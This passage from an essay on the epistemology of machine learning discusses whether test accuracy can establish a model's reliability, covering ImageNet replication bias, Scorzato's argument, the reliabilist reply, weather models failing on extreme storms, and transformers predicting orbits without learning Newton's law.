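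*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a reason why models were less accurate on Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet pictures than on the original ones. Recht and colleagues had matched new pictures to old ones by the share of workers who agreed with the label. Because only a limited number of workers judged each picture, some pictures scored well by luck and were harder to recognise than their scores suggested. After Engstrom and colleagues measured the agreement again and corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

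Comparisons between models held up better than their scores when the test changed, so it was safer to claim that one network beats another than that a network is 83% accurate. A difference between tests that people barely notice can change accuracy by ten points, for old methods with fixed features as well as for networks.

### Scorzato's argument that tests are not enough

Scorzato argues that better testing can't remove this difficulty. The argument starts from the distinction experimental physicists make between statistical and systematic errors. Statistical errors have a known distribution, so more data reduce them. If a scale's readings scatter by 10 grams, the average of 100 readings is good to about 1 gram. Systematic errors are all the others. If the scale always reads 50 grams too high, a million readings won't reveal it, and a user can find the fault only by checking the scale against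 something external, such as a standard weight.

1. Any estimate of a model's future errors rests on assumptions that data alone cannot establish.
2. The estimate is only as credible as those assumptions, so people must be able to identify and examine them.
3. Established scientific models use few assumptions to cover many phenomena, whereas a deep network carries a very large number.

So success on tests alone cannot establish that a network is reliable, and its reliability is harder to judge than that of a simple scientific model.

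For the first premise, Scorzato relies on a familiar point in philosophy, that infinitely many models fit any data set, however large, and that for any prediction, some of those models make it. Adding a measure of uncertainty doesn't help, because a Bayesian calculation compares models within a chosen class and can't justify the choice of class. A network's own confidence score is even weaker evidence, because networks have misclassified images with more than 99% confidence after changes too small for anyone to see.

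The third premise depends on what counts as an assumption. Scorzato counts everything needed to reproduce the model's predictions. A weather simulation may take millions of steps, but a few equations determine those steps, so a scientist can examine its assumptions without following each step. Humphreys would still call the simulation opaque. For a network, Scorzato includes the starting weights and the training data, because nobody has found a short list of rules that guarantees the same predictions regardless of the other details.

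This count may be too high, because researchers who retrain a network from different random weights usually get nearly the same accuracy, and some networks compress to small files. But in a 2020 study of "underspecification", Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained networks that differed only in their random starting points. The networks scored almost the same on ordinary test data, but their scores differed much more on data designed to stress them, such as blurred photographs. Details that make no difference to the usual test can therefore matter when conditions change, which supports Scorzato's decision to include them.

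Scorzato grants that the same philosophical problems affect all of science and that many tasks have no simpler model. He doesn't conclude that scientists should stop using neural networks.

### The reliabilist reply

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. For example, people could rely on their eyesight long before anyone understood the retina. The philosopher Alvin Goldman made this view prominent in the 1970s, and in 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied it to computer simulations. They proposed four grounds for trusting a method that nobody can follow: tests against known results, stability when conditions vary, a record of past successes and failures, and the judgement of experts.

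The reply is strongest where scientists can sample at random. Suppose they pick 1,000 cases at random from the population they care about, and a network gets 20 wrong. Its error rate in that population is then between about 1.2% and 3.1%, with 95% confidence. This calculation assumes that the selection was random, the labels are right and the network hasn't changed. It requires no assumptions about the network's weights, including how many there are. Scorzato's third premise is therefore irrelevant to claims about a population that scientists have sampled.

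Scorzato answers that scientists rarely want to stop there. They want to use the model next year or in another country, and the new cases may differ in ways nobody has thought of.

Reliabilists face a related difficulty, the generality problem. A success rate describes a type of process, but any one process belongs to many types, and their success rates can differ. The skin-cancer network that detects rulers, for example, does well in the clinics that supplied its photographs and is useless in a clinic that puts a ruler in every picture. Whether it detects melanoma reliably depends on which clinics one counts, and the test score doesn't determine which ones to count.

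The two sides therefore disagree much more about distribution shift than about cases like those already sampled. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

A sound method can fail when the data shift. Suppose the astronomers in the galaxy survey apply the same network to more distant galaxies, whose images are fainter. Half of these are spirals, but the network classifies only 40% as spirals. If the astronomers subtract the old overestimate of 0.05, they get 0.35, which is less accurate than the uncorrected figure. Their formula still gives a margin of about 0.03, although the estimate is off by 0.15. Angelopoulos and colleagues have extended their method to certain kinds of shift. A few hundred new expert labels from the distant galaxies would also fix the problem, but experts can't label cases that don't exist yet.

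### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasters face this problem with the most violent storms. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues (2025) studied it with FourCastNet, a network that forecasts global weather. They trained one version on all the weather from 1979 to 2015. They trained another on the same data without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above, and for others they removed these storms from only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific. They then tested the networks on Category 5 storms, the strongest kind, from 2018 to 2023.

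All the versions forecast global weather about equally well. But the version trained without any strong cyclones failed on the Category 5 storms. It predicted that a storm was coming but badly underestimated its strength, typically forecasting something like Category 2. The versions trained on strong storms in other oceans kept some skill in the ocean where their training data had none.

Forecasters would have had no warning from an average score. If one test case in 1,000 contains a violent storm, a model that fails on every storm can still be right 99.9% of the time. Scorzato has this kind of failure in mind. A generalization bound gives no guarantee here either, because it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training data.

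Yet Sun and colleagues discovered the failure by testing the network, without examining its weights. A reliabilist can say that the problem was the choice of test, and that a scientist who expects a particular shift should withhold the relevant cases from training and see how the network performs on them. The result for separate oceans gives this reply some support, because the network's performance partly held up under that shift. This remedy is harder to apply to a storm stronger than any on record. Researchers can withhold the strongest known storms and check whether a network extrapolates to them, but they then have to assume that it would extrapolate equally well to even stronger ones.

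Forecasters have a physical reason to trust a conventional weather model in such a storm, because the equations for moving air apply to strong winds as well as weak ones. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared several leading AI forecasting systems with the main physics-based model of the European weather centre. The AI systems are often more accurate for ordinary weather. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, the physics-based model was consistently more accurate, and the AI systems tended to underestimate how extreme the records would be. The equations don't guarantee a good forecast, since conventional models also contain approximations that people have adjusted to past weather. But the equations use a few assumptions to cover many phenomena, so scientists have been able to test them in many settings besides weather.

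### Orbits without Newton's law

Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether accurate prediction is a sign that a network has found the underlying law. They simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting stars and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. They used a program that searches for simple formulas to describe the forces the transformer predicted. The program produced a different formula for each sample of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's.

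A model can predict accurately within the range of its data and still have the wrong law. For the planets of our sun, the square of the period in years equals the cube of the average distance, measured in units of the earth's distance. A network could learn this rule and predict every planet's period correctly. But around a star with four times the sun's mass, a planet completes its orbit in half the time the rule predicts. Newton's law covers both stars because it includes the star's mass. A test on our own planets couldn't distinguish the two models, but anyone who read their formulas would see the difference.

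Vafa and colleagues tested whether the transformer could easily use something like Newton's law in a new task, so their negative result doesn't prove that it contained nothing of the kind. In 2026 Ziming Liu and colleagues traced the failure partly to how the transformer had learned. They had it predict positions as continuous numbers instead of choosing among small regions, and added noise to the earlier positions during training. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it formed internal quantities that corresponded to Newton's forces.

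So the failure isn't inherent in transformers, and knowing the mechanism is useful in practice. A network that fits ellipses and one that computes forces may predict familiar orbits equally well, but scientists have a much better reason to trust the second when a planet passes close to another star. Link uncertainty stays high for the first in such a case, however good its score. This supports what Wetzel and colleagues say about trust, but only for predictions that go beyond tested cases.

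### Whether simpler models fare better

An ordinary regression may avoid these problems. In the civil war studies, logistic regression did about as well as the complex models. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the aftershock network's score of 0.85 with a logistic regression that had two adjustable parameters, compared with the network's 13,451. Their model used only the distance from the fault and how far the fault had slipped. When a simple model performs equally well, a scientist has little reason to accept a network's extra assumptions.

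But simplicity does not protect a model against a shift. The older methods in the rebuilt image tests lost about as much accuracy as the networks, or more. A straight line can also fail badly outside the range of the data it was fitted to. The wind's power grows with the cube of its speed, so winds of 20, 30 and 40 metres a second carry power in the ratio 8 to 27 to 64. The straight line that best fits these three points gives 145 for a wind of 70 metres a second, but the correct value is 343. Like FourCastNet, the line badly underestimates the extreme case.

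The line's advantage is that users can see the danger, because it was fitted to wind speeds from 20 to 40 and 70 is plainly outside that range. An engineer who knows the physics will also object to a straight line. Scorzato makes this point about logistic regression and, with some reservations, about random forests. These models' inputs are quantities that people have defined, so users can say where the model should apply and refuse to predict elsewhere. The range of the training data is much harder to define for photographs, because nobody can list the features that matter. But users of a regression that leaves out an important input get no such warning. If doctors at a new hospital record a symptom differently, every number may lie within its usual range while the predictions go wrong.
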